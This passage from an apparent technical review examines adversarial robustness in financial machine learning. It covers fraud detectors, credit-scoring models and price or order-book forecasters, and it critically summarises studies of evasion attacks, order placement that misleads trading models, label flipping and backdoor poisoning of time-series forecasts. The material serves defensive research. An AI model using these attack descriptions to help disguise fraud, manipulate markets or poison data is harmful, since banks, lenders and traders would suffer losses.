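| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Different network connection | 3 |
| Different location | 4 |
| Different time, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Different amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
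| New card with the same characteristics | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Switching cards is expensive but very effective because it resets the card's history. If the number of recent payments had made the thief look suspicious, that number goes back to one.

Melo and colleagues tested the method on a payment network's private data. They kept about 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent, and around 250 engineered features from a production system. They trained on ten weeks of data, validated on the next four and tested on the following six.

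Adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30% in performance under moderate attacks. The strongest attacks reduced the undefended model to random guessing, while the hardened models held up much better. The cost was 4–7% of performance on clean data. (They measured performance at thresholds that flag at most 1% of legitimate payments, since a bank can't investigate many more false alarms.)

A model trained with a cost limit of 30, which rules out new cards, withstood low-cost attacks better than models trained with higher limits. A bank therefore has to decide before training which attackers concern it most.

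This study treats engineered features more realistically than the others, but Melo and colleagues call its costs illustrative, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment because the data is private. The simulated thief can see the model's exact score, which is more than a real thief usually knows. On the other hand, training and testing used the same kinds of changes, so a thief who makes other kinds might do better than the results suggest.

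### Training trees to resist attack

LightGBM and XGBoost use gradients in training, but they don't provide the input gradients that PGD needs. Melo and colleagues instead used a search that tries different changes and keeps whichever lowers the score most.

According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph used mixed-integer programming as early as 2016 to find inputs that fool a tree ensemble, then trained a more robust ensemble on them.

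A defender can instead change how each tree chooses its splits. Ordinary training picks the column and threshold that best separate the labels. Suppose that for ten past loans, the test "utilisation above 50%" classifies nine correctly, while "credit history under three years" classifies eight. Ordinary training chooses utilisation. But if four of the correctly classified defaulters had utilisation just above 50%, each could have paid off a little debt to fall below the threshold. In the worst case, the utilisation test then gets only five right. The credit history test still gets eight right, because borrowers can't quickly lengthen their credit history. Robust training compares these worst-case results and so chooses credit history.

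*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a rule of this kind. It illustrates the danger with an ordinary split that classifies ten points with 80% accuracy. If each point can move within a small box, its accuracy can fall to zero.

Later methods made training robust decision trees faster and more flexible. GROOT, the algorithm in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), scores a split by how mixed the labels on each side could become in the worst case, and trains trees about 100 times faster than earlier robust methods. It lets the user limit how much an attacker can change each feature, so a lender could set the limit for credit history to zero. TREANT, another algorithm, accepts more detailed rules about what an attacker can do but takes longer to run.

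*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) includes the cost of changing each feature in its training method. Compared with the best earlier robust method, this made boosted trees 1.25 times as robust and random forests 1.7 times as robust against the strongest white-box attack tested. The gains came from four general benchmark datasets, so they don't show how much the method would help a lender. In a separate experiment on detecting Twitter spam, one of the best models was 10.6 times as robust against an adaptive attacker.

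Limits on how much each column can change can't express a rule that links columns, such as utilisation equals balance divided by credit limit. Like standard adversarial training, robust split rules for decision trees train the model to keep predicting a false label when the inputs change slightly.

### Two tests on credit scoring

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network that predicts loan defaults. The attacks kept each feature within a valid range but didn't enforce relations between features. The numerical results come from one credit dataset, and the paper only outlines how the method would apply to fraud detection.

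The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Model | Clean data | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Adversarial training | 0.743 | 0.666 |

The hardened model loses 0.077 under attack, the same as the ordinary one, and only starts from a slightly higher level. These figures don't support Baviskar's conclusion that adversarial training recovers a substantial part of the lost performance. The training did improve calibration, which is how closely predicted default rates match real ones, cutting the calibration error under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03. This could help a lender set interest rates, even if the model is no better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones.

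The attack also raised the loan portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the size of the loan and the share lost on default. Those probabilities probably come from the attacked model. If so, the rise reflects a change in the model's estimates and doesn't mean the lender would lose 5% more. Applicants who cheated successfully would lower the estimate while raising the actual losses.

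Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested whether training a model against one attack also protects it from others. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and let the attacks change only six fields, including income, card balance and utilisation. For adversarial training, they used a mix of 80% clean and 20% altered records.

The table shows the AUROC of their transformer. *DeepFool* looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary. *Salt-and-pepper* noise sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. The mixed training used all the attacks.

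| Training data | Clean test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Salt-and-pepper test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training against FGSM helped against DeepFool but not against salt-and-pepper noise. Mixed training gave the most balanced protection and barely affected performance on clean data. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same general pattern on loans from another lender, Prosper.

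The score of 0.980 is suspiciously good, because the model did much better under attack than on clean data. It caught 94% of the defaulters whose records FGSM had altered, but only 68% of those with unaltered records. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the fields by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. A real applicant who changed their figures by some other amount might not produce a pattern the model recognises. Niewzwaag's team regards the smaller gains from training on DeepFool as better evidence that the model has become more robust.

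Niewzwaag and colleagues also allowed large shifts. They scaled each numerical column from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1, a tenth of the column's range. If the highest income left after they removed outliers was $250,000, an applicant could overstate their income by $25,000, about a third of the average. They also describe no rule linking utilisation to balance, so some of the altered records may be as impossible as the one the box attack produced for the loan applicant. They acknowledge that the attacks don't fully account for feasibility or lenders' checks.

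### Attacks that transfer between models

A fraudster usually has no access to a bank's model, but an attack designed on a substitute may still work. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Foe for Fraud* on 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. They used FGSM to alter frauds that a logistic regression had caught, which cut its recall (the share of frauds it detects) from 92% to 56%. They then gave the 36 altered frauds that evaded it to a random forest trained on the same data, which missed 34 of them (94%).

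This suggests that a bank can't rely on trees to block attacks designed on simpler models, but it doesn't show that a thief could carry out the attack. FGSM moved every column by 2.2, and 28 of the 30 columns are anonymised combinations of the original fields, so nobody outside the data provider can tell whether a real payment could have those values. For one payment, the step changed the amount only from 19.73 to 17.53 but changed the anonymised columns enough to disguise the fraud.

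Random changes of the same size might also have made the random forest miss many of these frauds, but Fok and colleagues didn't test this. They also report inconsistent results for the forest on clean data, with a recall of 95% but no missed frauds. They didn't test any defence.

The only result from a deployed system is smaller and more convincing. Cartella and colleagues designed 44 altered frauds on a substitute model and submitted them to a fraud detector in production. The detector gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six (14%) without human review. Even that success rate would be enough for a thief who can keep trying after many failures. The researchers withheld the details for security reasons, so it is unclear how typical the system was.

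### From evasion to poisoning

Resistance to evasion may be especially useful against a thief who must get several payments accepted to corrupt a detector. Suppose the thief needs five in a row because one flagged payment puts the account on hold. If each disguised payment has a 60% chance of passing, all five will pass about 8% of the time. If adversarial training cuts the chance for each payment to 20%, all five will pass about 0.03% of the time.

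That calculation assumes that the payments succeed or fail independently. In practice, a thief can reuse a disguise that works, and retraining the model on the accepted payments makes the next one more likely to pass. The salt-and-pepper results suggest that the benefit also disappears if the thief uses a kind of change that the defender didn't simulate.

A mask that locks the right columns for evasion may be wrong for poisoning. On IEEE-CIS, the FraudBench model looked safe because a fraudster can't change most of the columns it relies on. An intruder at a data vendor may be able to change some of those columns in the training data. To simulate that intruder, a defender would have to unlock them.

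Melo and colleagues update the engineered features of the payment under attack, which is all that evasion requires. A bank that simulated poisoning during training would also need to update the features of later payments that depend on the altered one.

The FGSM result on the Lending Club data may point to a risk of backdoors. The altered records made up a fifth of the training data, and the transformer learned to treat a regular shift in a few columns as a sign of default. An attacker who planted a similar pattern in records labelled "repaid" might be able to make a model associate that pattern with repayment, though Niewzwaag and colleagues didn't test this.

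## Adversarial training for price and order-book data and its tests against evasion

Resisting evasion helps keep poisoned data out of a bank's fraud detector, but it doesn't protect forecasting models in this way, because every order and trade enters the market's history whether or not it fooled anyone. Firms then train on that history at the next update. Resistance to evasion can still keep a trading firm from losing money on false orders or prices when they arrive, and nearly all the attacks described below are evasion attacks.

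### Feasible changes to a price series

Forecasting models often use returns, the percentage changes from one price to the next, as inputs, and each price affects two of them. If a share closes at $100, $101 and $102 on three successive days, the $101 close affects the returns on both the second and third days.

| Change | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Return on day 2 | Return on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
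| None | $100 | $101 | $102 | +1.00% | +0.99% |
| Second price raised by $1 | $100 | $102 | $102 | +2.00% | 0.00% |
| Both returns raised by one point | $100 | $102 | $104.03 | +2.00% | +1.99% |

Raising one price increases the first return and lowers the second by almost the same amount. Limiting the change to each return separately ignores this link and allows the third row, in which the price on day 3 is also false. If later returns stay the same, every later price is false too. These errors accumulate, so raising each of 60 returns by 0.1 percentage points lifts the final price by about 6%. To simulate someone who alters a few recorded prices, the defender should change the prices and recalculate the returns. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* includes an attack on a single value, alongside FGSM and a label-flipping attack, which is a form of poisoning.

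The size of the change should depend on how much the price normally moves, which can be measured by *daily volatility*, the standard deviation of a share's daily returns. If returns were normally distributed, a share with a volatility of 1% would move by more than 1% on about one day in three, and a share with a volatility of 3% would do so on about three days in four. A false price that is off by 1% is therefore much easier to hide in the second share. A limit of a quarter of daily volatility would allow changes of up to 0.25% for the first share and 0.75% for the second.

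A single share's daily volatility can also rise from 1% to 3% within weeks. Zeng and colleagues describe an attack on 30-day windows of stock prices with a perturbation budget based on typical daily volatility. That budget would be too large in a calm market and too small in a crisis. Current volatility is a better guide, provided that the defender measures it before altering the prices. Otherwise the simulated attacker could enlarge the budget by making the series more volatile.

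Daily data usually include the open, high, low and close. A share that peaked at $102 can't have closed at $102.50, so an attack that raises the close may also have to raise the high. In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert prices into returns and ratios for their market simulator. One ratio is the high divided by the close, which can't be less than 1. The ratios alone don't enforce every rule. If the price falls 2% from open to close, the open is about 1.02 times the close, so the high must also be at least about 1.02 times the close.

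Many models also use *technical indicators*, engineered features such as moving averages. Changing one closing price by $2 changes 20 successive values of a 20-day average by 10 cents each. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) alters only the price and recalculates all the indicators at every attack step, so the gradient includes the effect of each price on the indicators. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) predicts gold prices in Shanghai from a chart and a matrix of indicators, both computed from the same series. A false price would change both, so an attack on only one represents a fault inside the firm's own systems.

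Delays cause a different problem. Suppose a share jumps from $100 to $105 at 10:00, but a slow feed records the jump at 10:01. The two series differ by $5 for one minute, so a box would need a budget of $5 to include the delayed version. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues argue in *Fortifying Time Series* that the usual distance measures are incompatible with time series because small timing distortions can change the measured distance so much. They use *dynamic time warping*, which matches points that occur at slightly different times before comparing them. The two series are identical under this measure. However, a minute-old price could be very costly for a firm that trades every second.

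*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* describes attacks that distort the forecast for one series by altering a few past values of a small number of other series. A model that forecasts a large company's share price might therefore be open to attack through a related share that hardly anyone trades. The paper proposes an adversarial training algorithm that learns to generate such attacks while the forecasting model learns to resist them.

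These rules make a false record plausible, but they don't show that anyone could produce it. An intruder in a data feed can enter any price, while a trader can only place orders and can't be sure how the market will respond.

### Simulated orders that mislead trading models

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) built a simulator in which the attacker can only place orders. Their models use one minute of order-book data for Ford, General Electric or Nvidia to predict whether the price will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

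The models' input is a *size-weighted average* of the ten best buy and ten best sell prices, with each price weighted by the number of shares at that price. Buy orders have lower prices than sell orders, so a new buy order usually lowers the average and a new sell order usually raises it. If the book holds 100,000 shares at an average of $9.00, an order to buy 1,000 more at $8.95 lowers the average by about 0.05 cents.

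The attack solves

$$\max_{a}\; L\big(\theta,\,\mathrm{SWA}(x+p(a)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(a)\le c.$$

Here $a$ is the attacker's list of orders, $p(a)$ is their effect on the book $x$, and SWA is the size-weighted average. $C(a)$ is the money needed to pay for all the orders if they were filled, and the limit $c$ was $100,000. It works as follows:

1. The attacker adds a whole number of shares at some of the ten best prices on either side.
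2. The simulator keeps each order in the book until the historical data show a trade at that price, and then treats the order as filled.
3. It recalculates the average and the model's loss.
4. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the orders and repeats these steps until the model makes an error or the orders exceed the limit.

Goldblum and colleagues compared these orders with random orders with a budget of more than $2 million. The table shows accuracy for two of the three stocks. Guessing would score 33.3%.

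| Stock and model | No attack | Random orders | Optimised orders | Average capital for the optimised orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, fully connected network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, fully connected network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
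| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

The results for General Electric were similar to those for Ford. The successful orders on Ford amounted to at most 0.4% of the shares in the book. They cost the attacker less than a dollar on average, before fees, because few were filled and prices rose about as often as they fell.

Some of this weakness may come from the models' low accuracy. A model that is right 36% of the time probably gives all three outcomes similar probabilities, so a small change to the input can alter its prediction.

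Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford. Orders must be for whole shares, so the attacker can adjust the average only in coarse steps. A box attack that ignored this constraint might have made the Nvidia models look as weak as the Ford ones.

Goldblum and colleagues point out that this attacker has some impossible advantages. The attacker knows the right answer and the victim's model, and can see the whole minute before placing the first order. The team therefore also designed fixed sequences of orders that an attacker could place in any minute. They computed each sequence on past data, using a substitute model, to push predictions towards a chosen outcome.

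A sequence of orders designed on the fully connected network for Ford fooled that network 36% of the time, the LSTM 40% of the time and the linear model only 12% of the time. The orders made up 0.8% of the book. These percentages cover only cases that the model had classified correctly and that didn't already have the attacker's chosen label.

One sequence placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, which made the average appear to be falling. These patterns resemble spoofing, but nobody programmed the attack to spoof. Real spoofers would face other traders who react to their orders, whereas the simulator only adds orders to a recorded day. Goldblum and colleagues' results therefore show what a model would predict from an altered book, but don't show that the attacker would make money.

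Goldblum and colleagues didn't test any defence. To use adversarial training against their attack, a firm would run the simulator inside the inner maximisation and train on the altered order books with the original labels. PGD would need some changes because it moves each point back to the nearest allowed one, and the set of affordable orders has no unique nearest point. Goldblum and colleagues instead used random step sizes and stopped at the spending limit. Their attack can take up to 200 steps per example, so a firm would probably have to train against a shorter, weaker version.

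### Attacks on the slope of a forecast

Luszczynski's attacker edits the prices themselves to target N-HiTS, a neural network that forecasts a series by combining patterns at different time scales. Luszczynski trained the network on daily prices of 360 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. It uses 100 days of data to forecast the next 20.

Most attacks are designed to make the forecast as wrong as possible. Luszczynski argues that this gives the attacker no clear advantage, whereas an upward-sloping forecast might lead someone to buy. The *general slope attack* changes the slope of the line between the first and last forecasts. The *least-squares slope attack* changes the slope of the line of best fit through all the forecasts.

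The attacks could change each price by up to 2% of the share's median price. The table shows average results on the test stocks. The forecasts cover 200 days and were made by combining overlapping 20-day forecasts.

| Attack | Average error | Slope between end points, cents per day | Slope of best-fit line, cents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.15 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| FGSM | $2.57 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
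| Repeated FGSM | $3.38 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| General slope, upwards | $2.26 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Least-squares slope, upwards | $2.49 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The general slope attack doubled the slope between the end points but added only 11 cents to the average error, so a firm that monitors only forecast errors might not notice the attack. With a budget of 0.5%, the attack still raised the slope to 4.4 cents per day. Repeated FGSM caused a much larger error but hardly changed either slope.

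Some of the effect may come directly from the false prices. On a $100 share, lowering early prices by $2 and raising late ones by $2 adds $4 to the apparent rise, and even a sound model's output would partly reflect that. The attack also adjusts all 300 days of data together, using later prices to decide how to change earlier ones, which someone altering a live feed couldn't do.

Luszczynski proposes that malware could alter the prices inside the software that runs the model. But an attacker who can rewrite that software could also change the forecast directly, and adversarial training wouldn't prevent that. The attack is more relevant to someone who controls a price feed but can't reach the model.

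*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) defines another goal for the attacker, which is to move the forecast as far as possible from what the model would otherwise have predicted:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[Y_H\mid x+\delta]-\mathbb{E}[Y_H\mid x]\,\big\|^2.$$

$Y_H$ stands for the values on the future dates the attacker cares about, and $\eta$ is the budget. The attacker doesn't need to know the true future values, which nobody knows when the forecast is made.

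Standard adversarial training should in principle limit slope attacks, because a forecast that stays accurate under every change within the budget can't have a badly wrong slope. But training finds only some of the harmful changes, so a defender would have to test the slope separately.

Luszczynski did not try adversarial training and calls it infeasible for N-HiTS. The model takes overlapping windows of prices as input and forecasts prices, so the price on day 101 is a target for the window covering days 1 to 100 and an input to the next window. Changing that price in the stored series would change both the target and the input. Luszczynski concludes that every 100-day segment would need its own file, which would mean too many files for hundreds of stocks over ten years.

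This looks more like a software problem than a fundamental one. A program could copy each window when needed and change only the inputs in the copy, not the targets, without storing extra files. Luszczynski agrees that someone should test adversarial training and suggests using a model that doesn't take the price as an input.

Luszczynski instead tested a detector, a convolutional network trained to tell altered prices from real ones. It was right 52% of the time for the general slope attack and 56% for the least-squares attack, while guessing would be right about half the time.

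### RobustFTS

*RobustFTS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, combines adversarial training with two other defences for financial forecasts. It has these parts:

- It adds random noise to the inputs in proportion to current volatility. A finely tuned attack may stop working when the noise shifts the input, although an attacker who knows about the noise can look for changes that work for most random draws.
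- Its adversarial training limits the perturbations to realistic market movements.
- Its detector compares the forecasts of several models of different types. An attack designed for one type may not fool the others, so an unusual disagreement suggests manipulation.

The abstract reports a "robust prediction rate" of 73.2%, compared with 12.4% for the baseline, but doesn't define the term. If it means that an attack moves the forecast by less than some tolerance, the result depends heavily on the tolerance. The error on clean data matters too, because a model that always forecast zero would score 100% by that measure.

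The abstract gives only a combined result, so the share due to adversarial training is unclear. The 73.2% probably excludes the detector, which catches 89.4% of attacks, because counting those catches as successes would give a higher figure. The improvement may therefore come from the noise, the adversarial training or both. The difference matters to a firm choosing between them because adding noise takes far less computation.

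On clean data, the defence raises the root mean squared error, a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, by 2%. A model that explains 1% of the variation in returns has an error only 0.5% lower than a constant forecast of the average return, so a 2% increase would make it worse than the constant forecast. The increase would matter much less for a quantity that is easier to predict, such as volatility.

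The detector also flags 5% of genuine inputs. For a model that makes one forecast per minute, or 390 in a US trading day, it would raise about 20 false alarms a day. If one input in 1,000 were manipulated, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. The firm could skip flagged trades, but it would miss some good ones, especially if the models also disagree when markets are turbulent.

According to the abstract, adaptive attacks need further study. The detector depends on different types of network failing in different ways, but Goldblum and colleagues found that orders designed on one network also fooled a different type. This suggests that an adaptive attack might push all the models' forecasts in the same direction, fooling them without causing much disagreement.

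*RobustFTS* also compares models trained for a specific task with *foundation models*, which are trained on large collections of time series so that they can forecast new ones. The foundation models Lag-Llama and TimeGPT were 18 to 21 percentage points more vulnerable than the task-specific models. This result may not apply to every foundation model, because *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found large differences between them across several fields. TimesFM and TabPFN-TS were particularly sensitive, while UniTS was relatively robust, perhaps because it was trained on several kinds of task.

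### Training for better forecasts and trading policies

Like Feng and colleagues, whose stock forecasts came up earlier, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ASAT*, used adversarial training mainly to improve forecasts, not to stop an attacker. They predicted trading volume for 500 large Japanese stocks. Two of the authors worked at Mizuho Securities. They argue that a single budget makes little sense for a time series because some inputs matter more than others. They therefore set a separate scale $\alpha_i$ for each input $x_i$:

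$$\alpha_i\propto\frac{|x_i|}{|g_i|},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. If two inputs have the same value but the model is twice as sensitive to the second, the second gets half the budget. The aim is to stop the model from relying too much on a few inputs without disrupting training.

An attacker would instead concentrate on the sensitive inputs. The scale also depends on an input's size, which may have little to do with how much the input normally varies. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that their method made models about as robust to attack as standard adversarial training did.

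The table shows the mean squared error of their forecasts on clean data, so lower is better.

| Model | Hourly, ordinary training | Hourly, standard adversarial | Hourly, ASAT | Five-minute, ordinary training | Five-minute, standard adversarial | Five-minute, ASAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.808 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| LSTM | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
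| Transformer | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.626 |

The transformer benefited most from the new scales. The linear model improved almost as much with standard adversarial training, which for a linear model works much like a penalty on large weights. An ordinary penalty might have had the same effect. The LSTM hardly improved, and on the five-minute data its error was higher than the 0.700 obtained by taking the average volume of the previous 20 days.

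Trading volume is much easier to predict than returns, because busy times of day tend to stay busy, so gains in volume forecasts may not carry over to price forecasts.

Xia and colleagues train a trading program by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. At each step, the program can hold the asset, bet against it or close its position, and its reward is the return after fees. A second program, the adversary, learns to make the first one lose money. It can influence prices only indirectly, by altering economic indicators from which a generative model produces the market data that might follow.

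This could avoid many of the impossible records that a box produces, because the prices and ratios come from a model trained on real market data. But it works only as well as that model does. If the generative model has learned the wrong link between interest rates and gold, the trading program will be trained for the wrong kind of crisis.

The adversary represents economic uncertainty. Official statistics are published with a delay, so Xia and colleagues assume that actual conditions differ from the published figures by a limited amount. They report that their program had higher profits and lower risk than nine other methods across nine exchange-traded funds, including during the COVID pandemic. These results are useful evidence about economic shocks, but they don't show that the program could withstand a false order or a corrupted price history.

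### Differences between types of model

For an LSTM, the attack's gradient has to pass back through every step of the sequence, which was 6,000 steps long in Goldblum and colleagues' tests. Their LSTMs were the hardest models to fool on Ford stock with gradient attacks, but the easiest to fool with orders designed on another model. The researchers suspect *gradient masking*, in which the gradient gives an attacker little useful information but the model is still vulnerable. Adversarial training that relied on those gradients would train the model on weak attacks, and a test that used the same gradients would wrongly show that the training had worked. A firm could avoid this by designing some of the training attacks on another model.

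Feng and colleagues shorten the backpropagation path by perturbing only the LSTM's last internal layer, but their perturbation budget then can't be expressed in terms of orders or volatility.

Convolutional networks pass gradients through fewer steps, which makes PGD easier to use. PGD is harder to use when the input is an image of a price chart, because changing pixels freely could draw two closing prices for the same day. The defender has to change the prices and redraw the chart instead, and can use gradients only if the drawing program is differentiable. Feng and colleagues left convolutional networks for future work.

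A transformer can connect any two points in its input directly, so a false price from weeks ago may affect the forecast as much as a recent one. Zhang and colleagues perturbed every price and volume in the transformer's input, but not the element added to summarise the series. Gradient attacks can also miss weaknesses in large transformers. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, TimeMoE, which sends each input through only some of its sub-networks, resisted PGD but not black-box attacks. A firm that rents a foundation model may be unable to retrain it and would then have to rely on defences such as input noise and detectors.

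Reinforcement learning has no correct label to keep fixed, so the adversary tries to reduce the trading program's total reward over many steps. A bad decision also affects the next one, because the trading program may still hold a losing position. Both the trading program and the adversary keep changing as they learn, which can make training unstable. Xia and colleagues use *fictitious self-play*, in which each program trains against an average of its opponent's past behaviour. This stops the trading program from preparing only for the adversary's latest strategy.

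## Poisoning experiments on time-series and tabular models

Researchers have put false data into the training sets of several forecasting models. The attacks often succeeded with small amounts of false data. Some defences weakened the attacks, but none of the forecasting experiments below tested adversarial training against poisoned data. Two of the experiments used financial data, one on Google's share price and the other on exchange rates.

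### Flipped labels for Google shares

In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) flipped training labels as well as trying the evasion attacks mentioned earlier. Their convolutional network read 30 daily changes in Google's share price and chose "buy" or "sell" according to where it expected the price to be 14 days later. They trained it on prices from 2006 to 2014, which gives roughly 2,000 overlapping windows, and tested it on prices up to 2018. The attack had four steps:

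1. Train a model on the correct labels.
2. Simulate trading on every training window and rank the windows by profit.
3. Flip the labels of the least profitable 10%.
4. Train a new model on the altered labels.

The attack flips the labels of the windows where the first model made its most expensive mistakes. If that model bought before a sharp fall, the attack changes the correct label, "sell", to "buy", so the new model learns to repeat the mistake.

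The first model made a simulated profit of $2,748, while the poisoned one lost $915. Accuracy fell only slightly, because it weights every error equally, regardless of how much money the trade loses. A firm that monitored accuracy alone might miss the attack, though it would notice the trading losses. The detailed results support a significant drop in accuracy only for the evasion attacks, although the abstract implies one for every attack.

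It is unclear how much of this damage came from the poison. Gallagher and colleagues tested one share and appear to have trained each model once. The clean model's loss was 2.65 in this experiment but 4.95 in the evasion tests, a difference they attribute to retraining from random starting weights. The poisoned model's loss was 5.8, and the increase from 2.65 isn't much larger than the gap between the two clean models. Repeating the experiment with several sets of starting weights, and flipping a random 10% of labels for comparison, would give a more reliable estimate of the poison's effect.

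The attacker needs full access to the model as well as its labels. Gallagher and colleagues didn't test a defence and left adversarial training to future work. Neither standard adversarial training nor the kind that simulates poisoning is designed for false labels. Because the labels follow from the prices, it would be simpler and more effective for a firm to recompute them from an untouched copy of the prices and find every label the attacker flipped.

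### How false prices become false targets

A forecasting model's target is a later part of the same series that provides its inputs, so anyone who can alter the series can falsify the targets too. In an image dataset, labels are stored separately from the pictures, so changing the pixels leaves the labels unchanged.

Suppose an intruder changes six closing prices in a share's history. The first three form a small zigzag, which is the trigger. The next three are $1, $2 and $3 above the last genuine price before the trigger.

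| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True price | $50.00 | $50.10 | $49.95 | $50.05 | $50.10 | $49.90 | $50.00 | $50.10 |
| Poisoned price | $50.00 | $50.20 | $49.80 | $50.20 | $51.00 | $52.00 | $53.00 | $50.10 |

In the window whose input ends on day 4, the zigzag comes just before a $3 rise. A model trained on enough such windows may learn to forecast a rise whenever the zigzag appears.

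The false prices also affect other windows. If the model reads 12 days and forecasts the next 12, 29 windows contain at least one of the six false prices, but only one has the full trigger at the end of its input. Some of the others train the model on a sudden fall from $53.00 to $50.10, which never happened either.

Standard adversarial training could help or harm here. If it could change each price by up to 50 cents, it would often distort the zigzag, which might stop the model from learning the trigger. But it would still treat the false rise as the correct target, so it would train the model to forecast that rise from any history close to the poisoned one. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

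### BackTime

*BackTime* (2024) introduced a backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series at once. The attacker uses a graph neural network, which represents the links between series, to generate a trigger for each place in the data. The attacker tests the triggers on a substitute forecasting model, alternately improving the triggers and retraining the substitute. The paper reports effective and stealthy attacks on five real-world datasets.

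The attack's default settings poison 3% of the time points in 30% of the series. Each poisoned time point marks the end of a trigger and the start of a false target, so the attacker alters more than 3% of the values in those series. In a series of 2,000 trading days, 3% would be 60 time points. If each involved changing six days, as in the example above, the attacker would have to falsify up to 360 days, or 18% of the history. An intruder at a data vendor could do that, but a trader placing orders couldn't.

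*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the attack on PEMS03, a set of readings from 358 Californian traffic sensors. The undefended models followed the attacker's pattern more closely than they predicted real traffic. Their forecasts differed from the pattern by 14.2 on average when the trigger was present, and from the real traffic by 17.6 on clean data.

### BadTime and exchange rates

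BackTime was designed for forecasts of up to 12 steps. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended backdoors to forecasts of up to 720 steps by spreading the trigger over several series and placing each piece where it correlates most strongly with the later target.

Their attacker can do much more than a corrupt data vendor, because the victim outsources training and the attacker controls both the data and the training program. The program can insert a trigger and a false target into a copy of one window and leave overlapping windows unchanged, which someone who edits only the stored series can't do.

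One of the seven datasets is financial and contains the daily exchange rates of eight currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2016. The models take 96 days of rates as input and forecast the next 96. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training windows so that 14 days of false rates in each of two currencies would make the model forecast a 52-day hump in one currency.

The table shows the average errors, presumably in standard deviations, for five of the six models tested. The last three columns show the distance from the attacker's chosen forecast, so a low number there means the attack worked. For the ordinary model, that distance is measured without a trigger.

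| Model | Clean error, ordinary model | Clean error, BadTime | Distance from attacker's forecast, ordinary model | Distance, BackTime | Distance, BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.271 | 0.286 | 0.544 | 0.543 | 0.228 |
| TimesNet | 0.239 | 0.238 | 0.531 | 0.558 | 0.204 |
| iTransformer | 0.221 | 0.218 | 0.542 | 0.505 | 0.106 |
| TSMixer | 0.334 | 0.347 | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.175 |
| TimeMixer | 0.202 | 0.211 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.169 |

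BackTime barely moved most of these long forecasts, whereas BadTime moved all of them well towards the hump. Error on clean data hardly changed, so a firm that tested the returned model on genuine exchange rates would have no reason to suspect it. On electricity data, the attack still worked when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the windows.

To use the backdoor, an attacker must make two exchange rates follow a chosen path for 14 days. Hardly anyone could do that in the currency market, so the attacker would have to falsify the firm's data feed. Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at spotting the false exchange rates, because the attack builds its trigger from pieces of real data. But exchange rates are public, so comparing the feed with a second source would reveal the false data.

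Xiang and colleagues tested three ways of removing the backdoor from a delivered model, though not on the exchange rates. The victim could remove the least active parts of the network, continue training on clean data, or do both. Removing parts eliminated only 12–34% of the backdoor's effect. Further training eliminated 18–52% when it used 5% of the original data and 86–95% when it used half. A victim who retrains on half the data has redone much of the work they outsourced. Error on clean data stayed about the same after every defence, so the victim can't use it to tell whether the cleaning worked.

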